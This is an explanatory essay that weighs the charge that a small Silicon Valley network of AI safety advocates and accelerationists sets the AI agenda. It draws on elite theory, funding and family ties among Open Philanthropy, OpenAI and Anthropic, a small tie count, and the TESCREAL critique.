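# The criticism that a small circle decides the AI safety and AI acceleration agendas

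## The two camps and the argument against them

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, much of the public argument about artificial intelligence (AI) has been between two camps. Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible, with few restrictions. Safety advocates believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, perhaps human extinction, and want to control, slow or stop it. Reporters often treat the two camps as opposite ends of the debate.

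Some academics, journalists and former insiders think this picture is wrong. They argue that most accelerationists and most safety advocates come from one small circle of developers, investors and commentators, centred on Silicon Valley. In their view, the two sides quarrel in public but agree on the basics, and together they decide which questions about AI everyone else discusses, though nobody chose them to do so.

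### Who is in the camps

Accelerationism became a movement in May 2022, when a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc. *Forbes* later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a former research scientist at Google. *Tech Strikes Back*, a sympathetic account in The New Atlantis, says the movement's founders thought that fear had made the technology industry timid, and that people learn a technology's risks by building it. They also said repeatedly that they support work on making AI serve human welfare. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen publicly backed the movement and wrote a manifesto for it in 2023, in which he said that preventing an AI that would have saved lives is a form of murder. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, adds two further worries: that governments will use AI rules to control their citizens, and that big companies will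 use talk of safety to win rules that shut out small rivals. Fewer people call themselves e/acc now than in 2024, but the wing of Silicon Valley that backs President Trump continues much the same programme.

The safety camp is older. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, at first wanted superhuman AI as soon as possible, but in the early 2000s he came to think it would probably kill everyone. His readers became the rationalists, the community around the forum LessWrong, where many arguments about AI risk first took shape. Effective altruism (EA), a movement for doing the most good per dollar or hour, later supplied much of the money and staff. After ChatGPT's release, eminent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed the camp. Its members are badly split on what to do. Yudkowsky wants development to stop. Others think a cautious company at the front of the field does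 more good than a protester outside it, and they usually mean Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021.

Some very powerful people fit both descriptions. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. All three run frontier companies, which train the most capable models, and have kept building them. Marantz (2024), in the *New Yorker* report *Among the AI Doomsayers*, put Elon Musk's estimate of the chance of doom at 20 or 30 percent. Musk had nonetheless reasoned that if somebody was going to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most cognitive work, he might as well try to be first.

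Many other people fit neither camp. Researchers in AI ethics, such as Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, study the harms AI does now through bias, labour exploitation and surveillance. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to change the world roughly as electricity did and do not think superintelligence is imminent. Steve Bannon and other populists on the American right distrust the whole industry. Justen, whose employer takes money from the largest EA-linked funder, includes all of these people in his account of the debate. This is some evidence that even writers close to one of the camps do not fully accept the two-camp picture.

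### How critics put the charge

Gebru told Marantz that "the same people cycle between selling AGI utopia and doom". She added that the billionaires who build the systems also pay for the warnings about them. Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the research institute Gebru founded, made the same charge in KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine* in autumn 2025. Hanna said that boosters and doomers are "many of the same people", or move in many of the same circles, and cited people who work on AI safety inside the industry as evidence.

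That evidence supports a narrower claim than the one critics make. Safety researchers work at companies that build AI, and Altman has both promised utopia and warned of doom. But working on safety at OpenAI doesn't make someone an accelerationist, and Yudkowsky and Verdon remain on opposite sides. "The same people" may mean that the people who build AI overlap with those who worry about it, or that the worriers overlap with e/acc enthusiasts. Critics switch between these two claims, but testing each would require a different count.

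Other critics focus less on who belongs to the two camps than on what they believe. Emily Bender, a linguist and Hanna's co-author, told KQED that doomers and boosters both hold that AI is a real thing, imminent and inevitable, and disagree only about how it will turn out. "Inevitable" is unfair to Yudkowsky, who is trying to prevent it. Ethan Zuckerman had made a gentler version of the point in Prospect in early 2024, just after OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman and taken him back within days. Zuckerman traced both camps to a shared stock of ideas, which he called TESCREAL, an acronym coined by Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres for seven related movements that include transhumanism and effective altruism. He never claimed that the same people fill both camps, and he granted that both are sincere, but he objected that they neglect biased software in courts and benefit offices, and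 the question of whose knowledge goes into the models. A *Washington Post* analysis had found that one large training collection, drawn from 15 million websites, tilted heavily towards American and British sources.

Molly White, a critic of the technology industry, objected to the two-camp framing in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, written in the same months. She argued that the story has "far more than two sides" and that most people who care about responsible AI are not effective altruists. Both EA and e/acc assume that a superpowerful AGI is imminent. She wrote that anyone who accepts this has little attention left for the hidden workers behind AI systems, biased algorithms or artists' rights, and that this suits the people who stand to profit.

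Torres (2026) has since pushed the charge furthest, in *The Media Is Failing Us*. Torres belonged to the TESCREAL movement from 2009 to 2019, and so writes with real knowledge of it but also with a former member's quarrel. Torres claims that every major company in the race to superintelligence came directly out of the movement, that the founders wanted to bring about a posthuman future, and that profit became a large motive only after ChatGPT. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, makes a similar argument about the beliefs of the people who build AI, whom she calls a cult, and adds that "the kooks are now in power".

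White and Torres sound like allies, but they disagree about how much the philosophies shaped the companies. Torres holds that the ideas came first and the companies followed. White argues in Citation Needed that the philosophies let rich people justify their choices after the fact and hardly influence important decisions. Who read which forum in 2010 matters very much if Torres is right, but if White is right, it explains little about why anyone builds AI today, and a critic should look at investors and ownership instead.

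### The argument in four premises

Put in order, the charge runs like this:

1. **Overlap.** Accelerationists and safety advocates largely share one social and professional network.
2. **Shared assumptions.** The two camps hold the same basic beliefs about AI, so their dispute leaves out other options.
3. **Control.** This network decides what research, debate and policy on AI are about.
4. **Legitimacy.** It is wrong for so few people, chosen by nobody, to decide that.

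Conclusion: other people should decide.

Most of the critics state one or two of these premises and assume the rest. Gebru and Hanna assert overlap, Bender and Zuckerman assert shared assumptions, and Maréchal asserts both shared assumptions and control. Control and legitimacy are enough on their own to establish the conclusion, because if a few unchosen people decide and it is wrong that they do, someone else should decide. The argument fails without control, since a group of like-minded friends who decide nothing is no one else's business.

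The argument also comes in three strengths, and a reader who does not separate them will find it either obvious or absurd.

In its strongest form, the criticism holds that the dispute is staged, and that people warn of doom to draw attention away from what their companies are doing now. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, comes closest to saying this. He observes that the loudest prophets of superintelligence are building it, and he calls the turn from present harms to hypothetical catastrophe a sleight of hand, "neither accidental nor benign". That claim needs evidence of coordination or insincerity, but O'Sullivan mostly offers the observation that the warnings are convenient. Even other hostile critics disagree with him. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), thinks the warnings work as advertising, because a machine that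 could kill everyone must be worth a great deal of money, but he also thinks the people who give them are sincere. On his account, someone who believes in a ten percent chance of extinction, and who trusts his own conscience above his rivals', has a reason to build the thing first. The claim that the dispute is staged can be set aside, because sincere belief better explains the behaviour of both the company heads and Yudkowsky, who wants those companies shut.

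In the middle-strength version of the criticism, the quarrel is real, but the two camps are factions of one network, and they can loathe each other while still agreeing to keep everyone else out of the decisions. Most of the critics seem to mean this version, which requires all four premises.

The weakest version of the criticism is only that each group is small. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, argues that a handful of executives and officials are making high-stakes decisions in private meetings, an objection that does not depend on personal ties among them. Altman had said that the world should accept some bad things in exchange for the technology's benefits, and Austin replies that nobody elected Altman to make that trade. Two weeks earlier, company heads had signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners”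 are in and out of control*, the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards.

### What the overlap premise adds

If smallness is the problem, it doesn't matter whether the two groups overlap. Suppose that every accelerationist lived in Texas and every safety advocate in Norway, and that no member of one group had ever met a member of the other. Both groups would still be small, and voters would have chosen neither. On that view, the effort that critics spend on shared parties and shared funders is wasted.

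The best answer is that rivals from one network do not check each other. Two unelected groups can still do the public some good if they are real opponents, because each has a motive to expose what the other hides and to appeal to outsiders. Two firms bidding for the same contract will point out each other's faults, but less openly if their directors are in-laws and owe money to the same bank. A safety researcher who hopes for a job at a frontier company, or has friends there, has something to lose by attacking it. People who argue with each other every week may also come to see their own disagreement as the whole subject, and everyone outside it as uninformed.

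This is a claim about behaviour, so evidence that the two camps attend the same events cannot establish it. If it is true, the camps should treat each other more gently than they treat outsiders, and unite when outsiders threaten both. Agreement between them proves little, because strangers can share assumptions too. Insults between them don't disprove the claim either, because quarrels within a close group are often the nastiest.

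Closeness can also make a check stronger. The OpenAI directors who removed Altman in November 2023 included people who feared an AI catastrophe, and they could act only because they sat on the board. However, a person familiar with the board's thinking told Marantz that the directors had found Altman hard to govern and had no immediate safety danger in mind. The directors lost because staff and investors sided with Altman, which reflects money and loyalty to the company and is evidence against the idea that the directors held back. More recently, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned in public that AI might well escape human control and cause human extinction, as Seymour discusses in Jacobin. Fewer people would have listened to an outsider who said the same thing. Overlap therefore adds to the argument only if it mutes criticism more than it helps expose problems, and a critic has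 to show that it does.

### What would count as proof

Political scientists had the same debate about the United States as a whole in the 1950s. In *The Power Elite* (1956), the sociologist C. Wright Mills argued that the heads of the largest corporations, the military and the federal executive formed a single elite. They came from similar families and schools, knew each other, and moved between the top jobs in all three hierarchies. Mills did not think they conspired, and he allowed that they had factions, so his claim matches the middle-strength version of the criticism.

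Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, replied in 1958 in *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model*. Dahl complained that writers like Mills kept showing that a group had the means to rule and then concluding that it ruled. Means are not enough. A group with enormous resources that cannot agree on anything will get little done, so its real power depends on its unity as well as on what it could control. Nor does influence over one kind of decision imply influence over others. Dahl asked for three things before he would believe in a ruling elite:

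- The supposed elite must be a well-defined group.
- There must be a fair sample of key decisions on which its preferences run against those of other likely groups.
- In those cases its preferences must regularly prevail.

He then applied the approach to New Haven and found that mostly different people were influential in urban redevelopment, schools and party nominations.

Dahl's remark about unity gives the critics a second use for the overlap premise. If accelerationists and safety advocates really are one network, they may be able to act together, and then their combined resources matter. But his three conditions are hard for the critics to meet. The group has no agreed boundary. A definition loose enough to include Hinton, Musk and Andreessen will include nearly anyone prominent in AI, which makes the claim that the network sets the agenda close to true by definition. The camps also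 want opposite things on many of the big decisions. In July 2025 allies of the Trump adviser David Sacks tried to punish states for regulating AI. Justen recounts that the Senate rejected the measure 99 to 1, after Bannon and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren had ended up on the same side. Five months later Trump signed an executive order with much the same aim. This could count as a loss for the accelerationists or as a delayed win, but it is no test of a joint elite, because Amodei and many safety advocates had also opposed the measure. The useful cases for testing the middle-strength argument are those in which both camps wanted one thing and outsiders wanted another.

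Critics of the AI debate can answer that Dahl's test misses the kind of power they have in mind. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz made this objection in 1962, in *Two Faces of Power*. They argued that people exercise power when they win a fight over a decision, but also when they shape values and procedures so that only questions harmless to themselves come up. Studying recorded decisions won't reveal this second kind of power. It is now called agenda-setting, which means deciding which questions and options get considered, as distinct from choosing among them. Hanna's favourite example fits this definition. In late 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, asked the guests at a forum on AI for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to AI ending in catastrophe. Hanna told KQED that this was the wrong question, because fake pornography and automated weapons targeting were already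 doing harm. But the forum was the eighth of nine, and earlier ones had dealt with work, elections, privacy and copyright.

As a theory, agenda-setting can explain too much, because a question that nobody discusses might have been suppressed or might just be dull. To get evidence about inaction, the political scientist Matthew Crenson compared two neighbouring Indiana steel cities with similarly dirty air in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971). East Chicago passed pollution controls in 1949. Gary, which U.S. Steel had built and dominated, waited until 1962, although the company had done very little openly to oppose controls.

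A similar comparison for AI would mean finding places or periods in which the network was weak and checking whether present harms got more attention there. O'Sullivan's own material shows that this would require fine distinctions. He holds that talk of superintelligence has pushed present harms into the background, but he also notes that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered civil rights, labour and discrimination. His objection is that the order kept its most forceful obligations for the largest models. The dispute is therefore over how forcefully the order addressed present harms and who kept it from going further.

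## Whether the two camps form one social and professional network

The premise that the two camps overlap is the easiest of the four to check, because jobs, grants and investments leave records. Those records show many ties between safety advocates and the companies that build AI, but very few between safety advocates and accelerationists.

### What different ties can carry

Open Philanthropy, which has been the largest funder of work on AI risk, has had to decide in practice which personal ties matter. The foundation, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It asks staff who investigate grants to declare ties that might affect those grants, whether to relatives, romantic partners, close friends, past employers, mentors or anyone who supports them financially. Its lawyers then list the conflicts serious enough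 to need action.

A job at an AI company gives someone a salary to lose and inside knowledge that a contract may forbid them to share. It also teaches habits of thought that people keep after they leave. But a former employee who holds no shares owes the company little, and some of the harshest critics of AI companies used to work for them.

Investments and grants create different pressures. An investor wants the company to do well but has no control over it unless the stake is large or comes with a board seat. A grant gives the funder no claim on profits, but someone who lives on it has a reason to keep the funder happy.

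Spouses and friends trust each other, share gossip, and find it painful to attack each other in public. These ties don't give either person authority over the other, and many couples vote for different parties. Sharing a house or office mainly gives people more chances to talk, and someone who hears the same argument every day may forget that it is open to dispute. Appearing on the same conference stage is hardly a tie, although critics' histories of AI often rely on such appearances.

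### From the Singularity Summits to Anthropic

The oldest link between the camps is the Singularity Summit, an annual conference about technologies, above all AI, that might surpass human intelligence. It was run by Yudkowsky's organisation, the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI's archive of the talks, *Singularity Summit*, the institute founded the conference in 2006 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Peter Thiel, the venture capitalist who co-founded PayPal. In October 2009 more than 800 people attended the New York meeting, where a weekend ticket cost $498. Forbes (2009) reported that Thiel had by then given the institute more than $100,000.

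Thiel and Yudkowsky also sat on a panel together that year. According to The New Atlantis's report from the event, Thiel told the audience that once he had heard of the Singularity, it was natural to get on board and "save the world".

The gifts are good evidence of a tie, but the panel isn't. Over the years the summits' speakers also included the environmentalist Bill McKibben, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the novelist Cory Doctorow and the AI researchers Gary Marcus and Melanie Mitchell, several of them well-known sceptics, so speaking at a summit doesn't show that someone belonged to the network.

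Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg both spoke at Yudkowsky's conference in 2010, the year they co-founded DeepMind. Hassabis went to a party at Thiel's house and talked to him about chess. Thiel made DeepMind's first major investment, according to Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023), which took the story from *The New York Times*. LittleSis, a database of connections among powerful people, says the two men had met at the conference. A database entry is weak evidence by itself, but this one fits the programme that MIRI published. The conference was run by people who feared advanced AI, yet it seems to have helped start one of the companies that went on to build it.

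Some accounts name Jaan Tallinn, along with Thiel, as one of DeepMind's first investors. Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, is one of the largest private donors to AI safety and has given money to MIRI. In response to a forum post titled *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he wrote that he had not taken part in the first round. His fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 percent of the company. The post's author accepted the correction. A stake that small might get an investor's views heard, but it isn't enough to control the company's direction.

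Elon Musk celebrated his birthday in July 2015 at a Napa Valley resort with only family and friends, including Larry Page, then chief executive of Google, according to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023). Five months later Musk helped to found OpenAI, largely so that Google would not have advanced AI to itself. He has since said that his friendship with Page ended over AI safety. Musk and Thiel were among the donors who promised OpenAI $1 billion, according to *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future* (Dodds, The Independent, early 2024). Thiel had already backed Yudkowsky's institute and DeepMind.

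The best-documented link between the two camps is Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI of $30 million over three years, which *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) described in March of that year. Open Philanthropy received no shares, but in return its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee safety and governance. He also planned to visit the company about once a week. Open Philanthropy expected the partnership to do more good than the money. It reasoned that if powerful AI came early, a company at the front of the field would have far more influence over events than any group that worked only on risk. It also hoped to connect OpenAI with safety groups it funded elsewhere.

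The foundation discloses at the end of the write-up that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Earlier in the document, the foundation explains that it had picked out OpenAI and DeepMind as the two leading companies largely on the advice of its technical advisers, two of whom worked at OpenAI. That judgement proved right, but the ties between the funder and the organisation it was paying were very close.

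Those ties didn't stop OpenAI's directors from opposing Altman. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. Helen Toner, who had once worked for the foundation, joined the board that year and voted to remove Altman in 2023.

By then the Amodeis had left as well. Dario Amodei led the work on GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, but found that others made the decisions about governance, safety studies and releases. In an interview covered in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure*, he said he left because he had lost trust in the sincerity of OpenAI's leaders, and denied that the reason was a technical disagreement. He and several colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021. The company's announcement of its first funding round named Tallinn as the lead investor. Notice.co's *Anthropic Report* (2024), a data sheet for investors, also lists him as an investor,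 along with Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist whom a jury later convicted of fraud.

Karnofsky, who was already married to Daniela Amodei, joined Anthropic in January 2025. The company didn't announce the hire, which Mathews and Goldman (2025) first reported in *Fortune* after he updated his LinkedIn page. He helps design the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules on what precautions it must take as its models grow more capable. He came from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank where he wrote about the principles behind voluntary commitments of this kind, according to *Holden Karnofsky*, a profile by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists his wife as the company's president and board chair, and his brother-in-law as its chief executive.

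Other people have moved between the companies without such a family connection. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, went to Anthropic and soon left for a new company started by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup*). Another co-founder, Andrej Karpathy, joined Anthropic in May 2026. These moves spread know-how among rivals, but they are weak evidence of whether a person is worried or enthusiastic about AI.

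### Counting the ties among ten names

A history like this describes the links between people and omits the pairs with no connection. Counting both linked and unlinked pairs gives a fairer picture, even in a small example.

This section looks for ties among ten people and organizations. Five are from the safety side: MIRI, Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky, Christiano and Tallinn. The other five are accelerationists or close allies: Verdon, Andreessen, Thiel, the Trump adviser David Sacks, and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator and whom Dodds lists among e/acc's fans. A pair counts as tied if one has employed, advised, funded or invested in the other, or if the two are related, have shared a home or have sat on the same board. Praise on social media and appearances on the same stage don't count.

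Ten names make 45 possible pairs. Most of the ties on the safety side have already been mentioned. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* records the remaining one, a grant of $3.75 million over three years. On the accelerationist side, Thiel ran PayPal with Sacks and sat on Facebook's board with Andreessen. He also co-founded the data company Palantir, where Tan was an early employee. The last row of the table omits the accelerationists and pairs the five safety names with three companies.

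| Pairs | Possible | Ties found | Which |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the safety five | 10 | 5 | Open Philanthropy with MIRI, Karnofsky and Christiano; Karnofsky with Christiano; Tallinn with MIRI |
| Within the accelerationist five | 10 | 3 | Thiel with Sacks, Tan and Andreessen |
| Across the two camps | 25 | 1 | Thiel with MIRI |
| Safety five with OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind | 15 | 6 | OpenAI with Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky and Christiano; Anthropic with Karnofsky and Tallinn; DeepMind with Tallinn |

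Eight of the nine ties among the ten names, or 89 percent, join members of the same camp. Network researchers call this share homophily. If the ties had fallen at random, it would have been about 44 percent, because 20 of the 45 possible pairs are within a camp. Only 4 percent of the pairs across the camps have a tie, compared with 40 percent of the pairs made up of one of the safety five and one of the three companies.

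The result depends heavily on the ten names chosen, and a different selection could be used to support or undermine the overlap premise. The only tie across the camps belongs to Thiel, who is an awkward fit as an accelerationist because he complains about technological stagnation more than he campaigns for AI. Removing him leaves no ties across the camps or among the remaining accelerationists. Replacing Verdon with Altman raises the number of ties across the camps to at least two, because Altman and Karnofsky served together on OpenAI's board. The safety list was also bound to contain at least one internal tie, since it includes both a foundation and the man who ran it.

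The count is almost certainly too low as well, and it misses more for venture investors, who have no duty to publish anything, than for a foundation that publishes its grants. But the foundation's records are incomplete too. According to Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, the foundation generally stopped publishing personal relationships in August 2017, five months after the OpenAI grant, and took most of the old disclosures off its website. It kept a few that people had already discussed in public, and gave the privacy of staff and grantees as one of its reasons. That is a fair reason, but the shared house is public knowledge mainly because the foundation made the grant before the policy changed. Outsiders can't tell how many similar arrangements came later.

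The count also weights a marriage the same as a gift from 2009. The example can therefore show where ties cluster, but not how closely connected the whole network is.

### Dinner parties, couples and colleagues

Reporters have described social ties that grants databases don't record. For his *New Yorker* report, Marantz went to dinner parties in Berkeley at the home of Katja Grace, who runs a project that surveys AI researchers about when they expect machines to match people. He found a very small world in which everyone's lives were entangled, and thought this would have been unremarkable if so much money had not been involved. An employee of one organisation funded by Open Philanthropy told him that they had once asked about the foundation's conflict-of-interest policy and got a laugh in reply. The foundation does have a written policy, so the anecdote may be better evidence of the mood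 than of the rules.

The fullest account of these ties is Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, written in late 2025. Transformer gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, so it had some reason to go easy on the people it describes. The article gives the example of METR, a non-profit that tests the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier companies, and it has hired former staff of Coefficient Giving and other effective altruist organisations. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano set up after he left OpenAI. Christiano later became head of safety at the US government's centre for AI standards, and he is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving.

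According to Transformer, a safety researcher in the Bay Area almost always has close friends, colleagues or lovers at a frontier company or in the same office. These ties also affect who gets into the field. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take someone he already knows, because he has to vet a stranger from the internet. Many employers would say the same, but in a field this small, the habit keeps out people who didn't move to Berkeley.

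Neither account puts accelerationists at the centre of this social world. The diners Marantz describes and the couples Transformer describes come from safety organisations, their funders and the AI companies. The best source on the other subcultures is Jasmine Sun, a journalist who has attended the industry's parties and conferences and held hour-long, off-the-record interviews with researchers at frontier companies. In June 2026 she described her findings to Qureshi, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a careers charity in the effective altruist movement.

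Sun found many factions in the city. Some of the researchers she met were libertarians, some were on the left and some had no interest in politics. When she asked what they would tell an ordinary 17-year-old with average grades, almost all of them said they had no idea and expected that few jobs would be left. A few influential people said they would be content, or even happier, if machines ended up running the world. Sun didn't think this view was common inside the companies.

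She also reported that "doomer" has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley, where people admire someone who builds something disruptive. She thinks this puts impressionable young people off careers in safety, though technical safety research seems to suffer less, partly because eminent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton share the concerns behind it. The use of "doomer" as an insult counts against the claim that the two camps form a single social circle.

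Sun's interviews do support the critics' charge of insularity. She thinks AI researchers live in such closed communities that they don't realise how unattractive their idea of paradise is to other Americans, who mostly want to work. But her subjects spoke anonymously, and some were her friends, so nobody can check how typical they were.

### Few institutions and a lot of hostility

E/acc has held some parties but has built little like the safety camp's grants, fellowships and shared offices, through which ties can form. Malcolm Collins, who leads a movement to raise birth rates, looked for allies in e/acc and told Dodds that the accelerationists didn't seem to hold conferences or run foundations. He found memes, blog posts and a loose set of people who had adopted the label. His impression, as an outsider, was not quite accurate. Dodds also describes an e/acc gathering of about 65 people,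 including well-known founders and investors, and a club night in November 2023 that drew hundreds, which Verdon's company, Extropic, helped to pay for. The investors who back e/acc, such as Andreessen and Tan, have few known ties to safety charities.

The musician Grimes played at the club night because she wanted to encourage discussion in "enemy territory", although she said she deeply disagreed with e/acc. Her appearance is an example of contact between the camps, but one evening doesn't establish a lasting tie. In-person overlap is hard to measure because clubs and group houses don't publish guest lists, and an analysis of who follows whom among AI accounts on X covers only online attention.

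The hostility is much easier to document. Verdon has repeatedly called effective altruism a "death cult". On the evening that OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, a young entrepreneur from the e/acc side announced that his camp was at war with "doomer" terrorists. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Dodds that e/acc comforts researchers who earn huge salaries for automating other people's jobs by giving them a cosmic story in which they are the heroes. Thiel, the one man in the ten-name example who had funded the other side, turned against it. In private lectures in 2025, which *The Washington Post* reported from recordings, he gave Yudkowsky as an example of someone who might be the Antichrist.

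Amodei is hostile to people in both camps. In the interview that The Decoder covered, he called the argument that nobody could ever make AI safe "gobbledegook", and said that some accelerationists were chasing adrenaline and had no humane sense of what the technology was for. He gets very angry when people call him a doomer. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has accused him of thinking that only he can build AI safely and therefore wanting to control the industry, which Amodei called an "outrageous lie".

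Torres can reply that the argument between effective altruists and e/acc is "a family dispute", as Torres told Dodds. Families do fight, but if warmth and hatred between the camps both count as proof that they are one family, no evidence could disprove the claim. A better test is whether the two sides treat each other more gently than they treat outsiders, as members of one network should, and on this evidence they don't. Accelerationists aim their worst insults at safety advocates and rarely bother with the AI ethics researchers whom both camps are supposedly keeping out.

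Among the companies, by contrast, leaders quarrel bitterly while people below them move easily between rivals. Musk sued Altman, and the trial ended on 18 May 2026 with judge and jury on Altman's side. Karpathy, who had co-founded OpenAI and then worked for Musk at Tesla, joined Anthropic the next day, according to IBTimes UK's *Who Is Andrej Karpathy?*. He could work for one rival after another because they all wanted the same skills. Nobody in the sources moves between MIRI and Extropic in this way.

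### Whether other young industries look the same

Small, new fields are usually incestuous, a point Transformer makes in the safety camp's defence. For close to a decade, hardly anyone worked on AI risk, so the people who did were bound to know each other. Academics marry each other so often that a couple's struggle to find jobs at the same university has a name, the two-body problem.

Silicon Valley's chip industry offers a closer comparison. In the late 1950s eight engineers left the company of William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, and founded Fairchild Semiconductor. Fairchild's employees then left to start dozens of other chip companies, including Intel. In *Regional Advantage* (1994), the economic geographer AnnaLee Saxenian describes how these engineers constantly changed jobs, drank in the same bars and traded technical advice with competitors. She notes that fewer than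 two dozen of the 400 people at one industry conference in 1969 had never worked for Fairchild. By that standard, the ties among AI companies are not unusual. Colleagues in Silicon Valley who fell out with their boss have long started rival companies nearby, and the departures from OpenAI that led to Anthropic fit that pattern.

The comparison with Fairchild breaks down because the ties in AI run between the companies and the people who are supposed to check them. Fairchild's former employees were mostly competitors, suppliers and customers of one another, and nobody relied on them to warn the public about semiconductors. METR, by contrast, exists to find out whether a company's model is dangerous. A director of the foundation that paid for much of the outside scrutiny shared a house with two OpenAI researchers and was engaged to the sister of one of them.

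Other professions treat ties of this kind as a problem even when everyone involved is honest. American securities rules, for example, bar an accountant from auditing a company whose finances the accountant's spouse oversees, because outsiders can't tell whether the couple cheated. Safety testing has developed without an equivalent rule, partly because so few people had the skills that a strict one might have left nobody to do the work.

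This supports a narrower claim about overlap than most critics make, but a more serious one than a complaint about parties. Accelerationists and safety advocates mostly keep to their own circles. The overlap that matters is between safety advocates and the companies they watch, because it could blunt criticism when the public most needs to hear it. So far, the evidence shows only the opportunity for this to happen. Transformer's sources generally thought that people handled the conflicts in good faith, and its reporter found the appearance of a conflict of interest more often than proven harm.

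## Whether the two camps share one set of beliefs

Safety advocates and accelerationists mostly keep to their own circles, but critics can still argue that both camps took their basic beliefs about AI from one source, and that these beliefs rule out options other people would want considered. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres made the most detailed attempt to prove this in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published in *First Monday* in April 2024.

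### Seven movements and their ancestor

Gebru and Torres asked which ideologies drive the race to build AGI. According to Jaiswal's 2025 summary of their paper, also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they read the writings of leading figures in the race, followed reporting on who had funded what, and drew on histories of eugenics. The acronym TESCREAL began as a way to save space. Torres explained at a live event, published by Truthdig as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, that the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom by himself had links to all seven movements it covers, and that listing them after every name made the paper unreadable.

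The dates below come mostly from Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an online companion to the paper.

| Movement | Beginnings | Central belief |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Word from 1957, organised from the late 1980s | People should use technology to become more than human |
| Extropianism | 1988 | Intelligence and order can grow without limit, best of all in free markets |
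| Singularitarianism | 1991 | Self-improving AI will bring change too fast to follow |
| Cosmism (modern form) | 2010 | Our posthuman descendants should spread through space and re-engineer it |
| Rationalism | 2009 | People can train themselves to reason better, and AI is among the most important things to reason about |
| Effective altruism | 2011 | People should do the most good they can with what they have |
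| Longtermism | Late 2010s | Shaping the far future matters more than nearly anything happening today |

Gebru and Torres trace all seven ideologies back to eugenics, the project of breeding better humans that Francis Galton named in 1883. Its first supporters wanted the "fit" to have more children and the "unfit" to have fewer, and California sterilised people on those grounds from 1909 to 1979. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. In their account, transhumanists later pursued the same aim through genetic engineering, which promised to change people within a single generation.

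They also argue that the old attitudes persisted. Torres found an email from the 1990s in which Bostrom claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people. Bostrom apologised in 2023, but Torres thinks he did not withdraw the claim.

These movements see AGI as the quickest way to reach the future they want, in which people live indefinitely, machines produce everything and civilisation fills the galaxy. Ben Goertzel, a cosmist who co-edited the first book on AGI in 2007, wrote of building "transhuman AGI". Legg, later of DeepMind, had suggested the term AGI to him. That hope then led to fear, because a badly built AGI would kill everyone and prevent that future. Bostrom warned in 2014 that doom was the default outcome but still held that people should build a safe version. In Gebru and Torres's reading, both the hope and the fear become reasons to build AGI, provided the right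 people do it.

The line of descent is clear for Goertzel, and for Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who both took part in the Extropian movement. It is much weaker for effective altruism, which began with a concern for global poverty that did not come from Huxley. *TESCREAL*, a later encyclopedia entry by Torres, adds nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism as a second origin. Gebru and Torres accept that many people who work on AGI know nothing of these ideologies. They claim only that the founders and funders know of them, and that this is enough to drive the AGI race.

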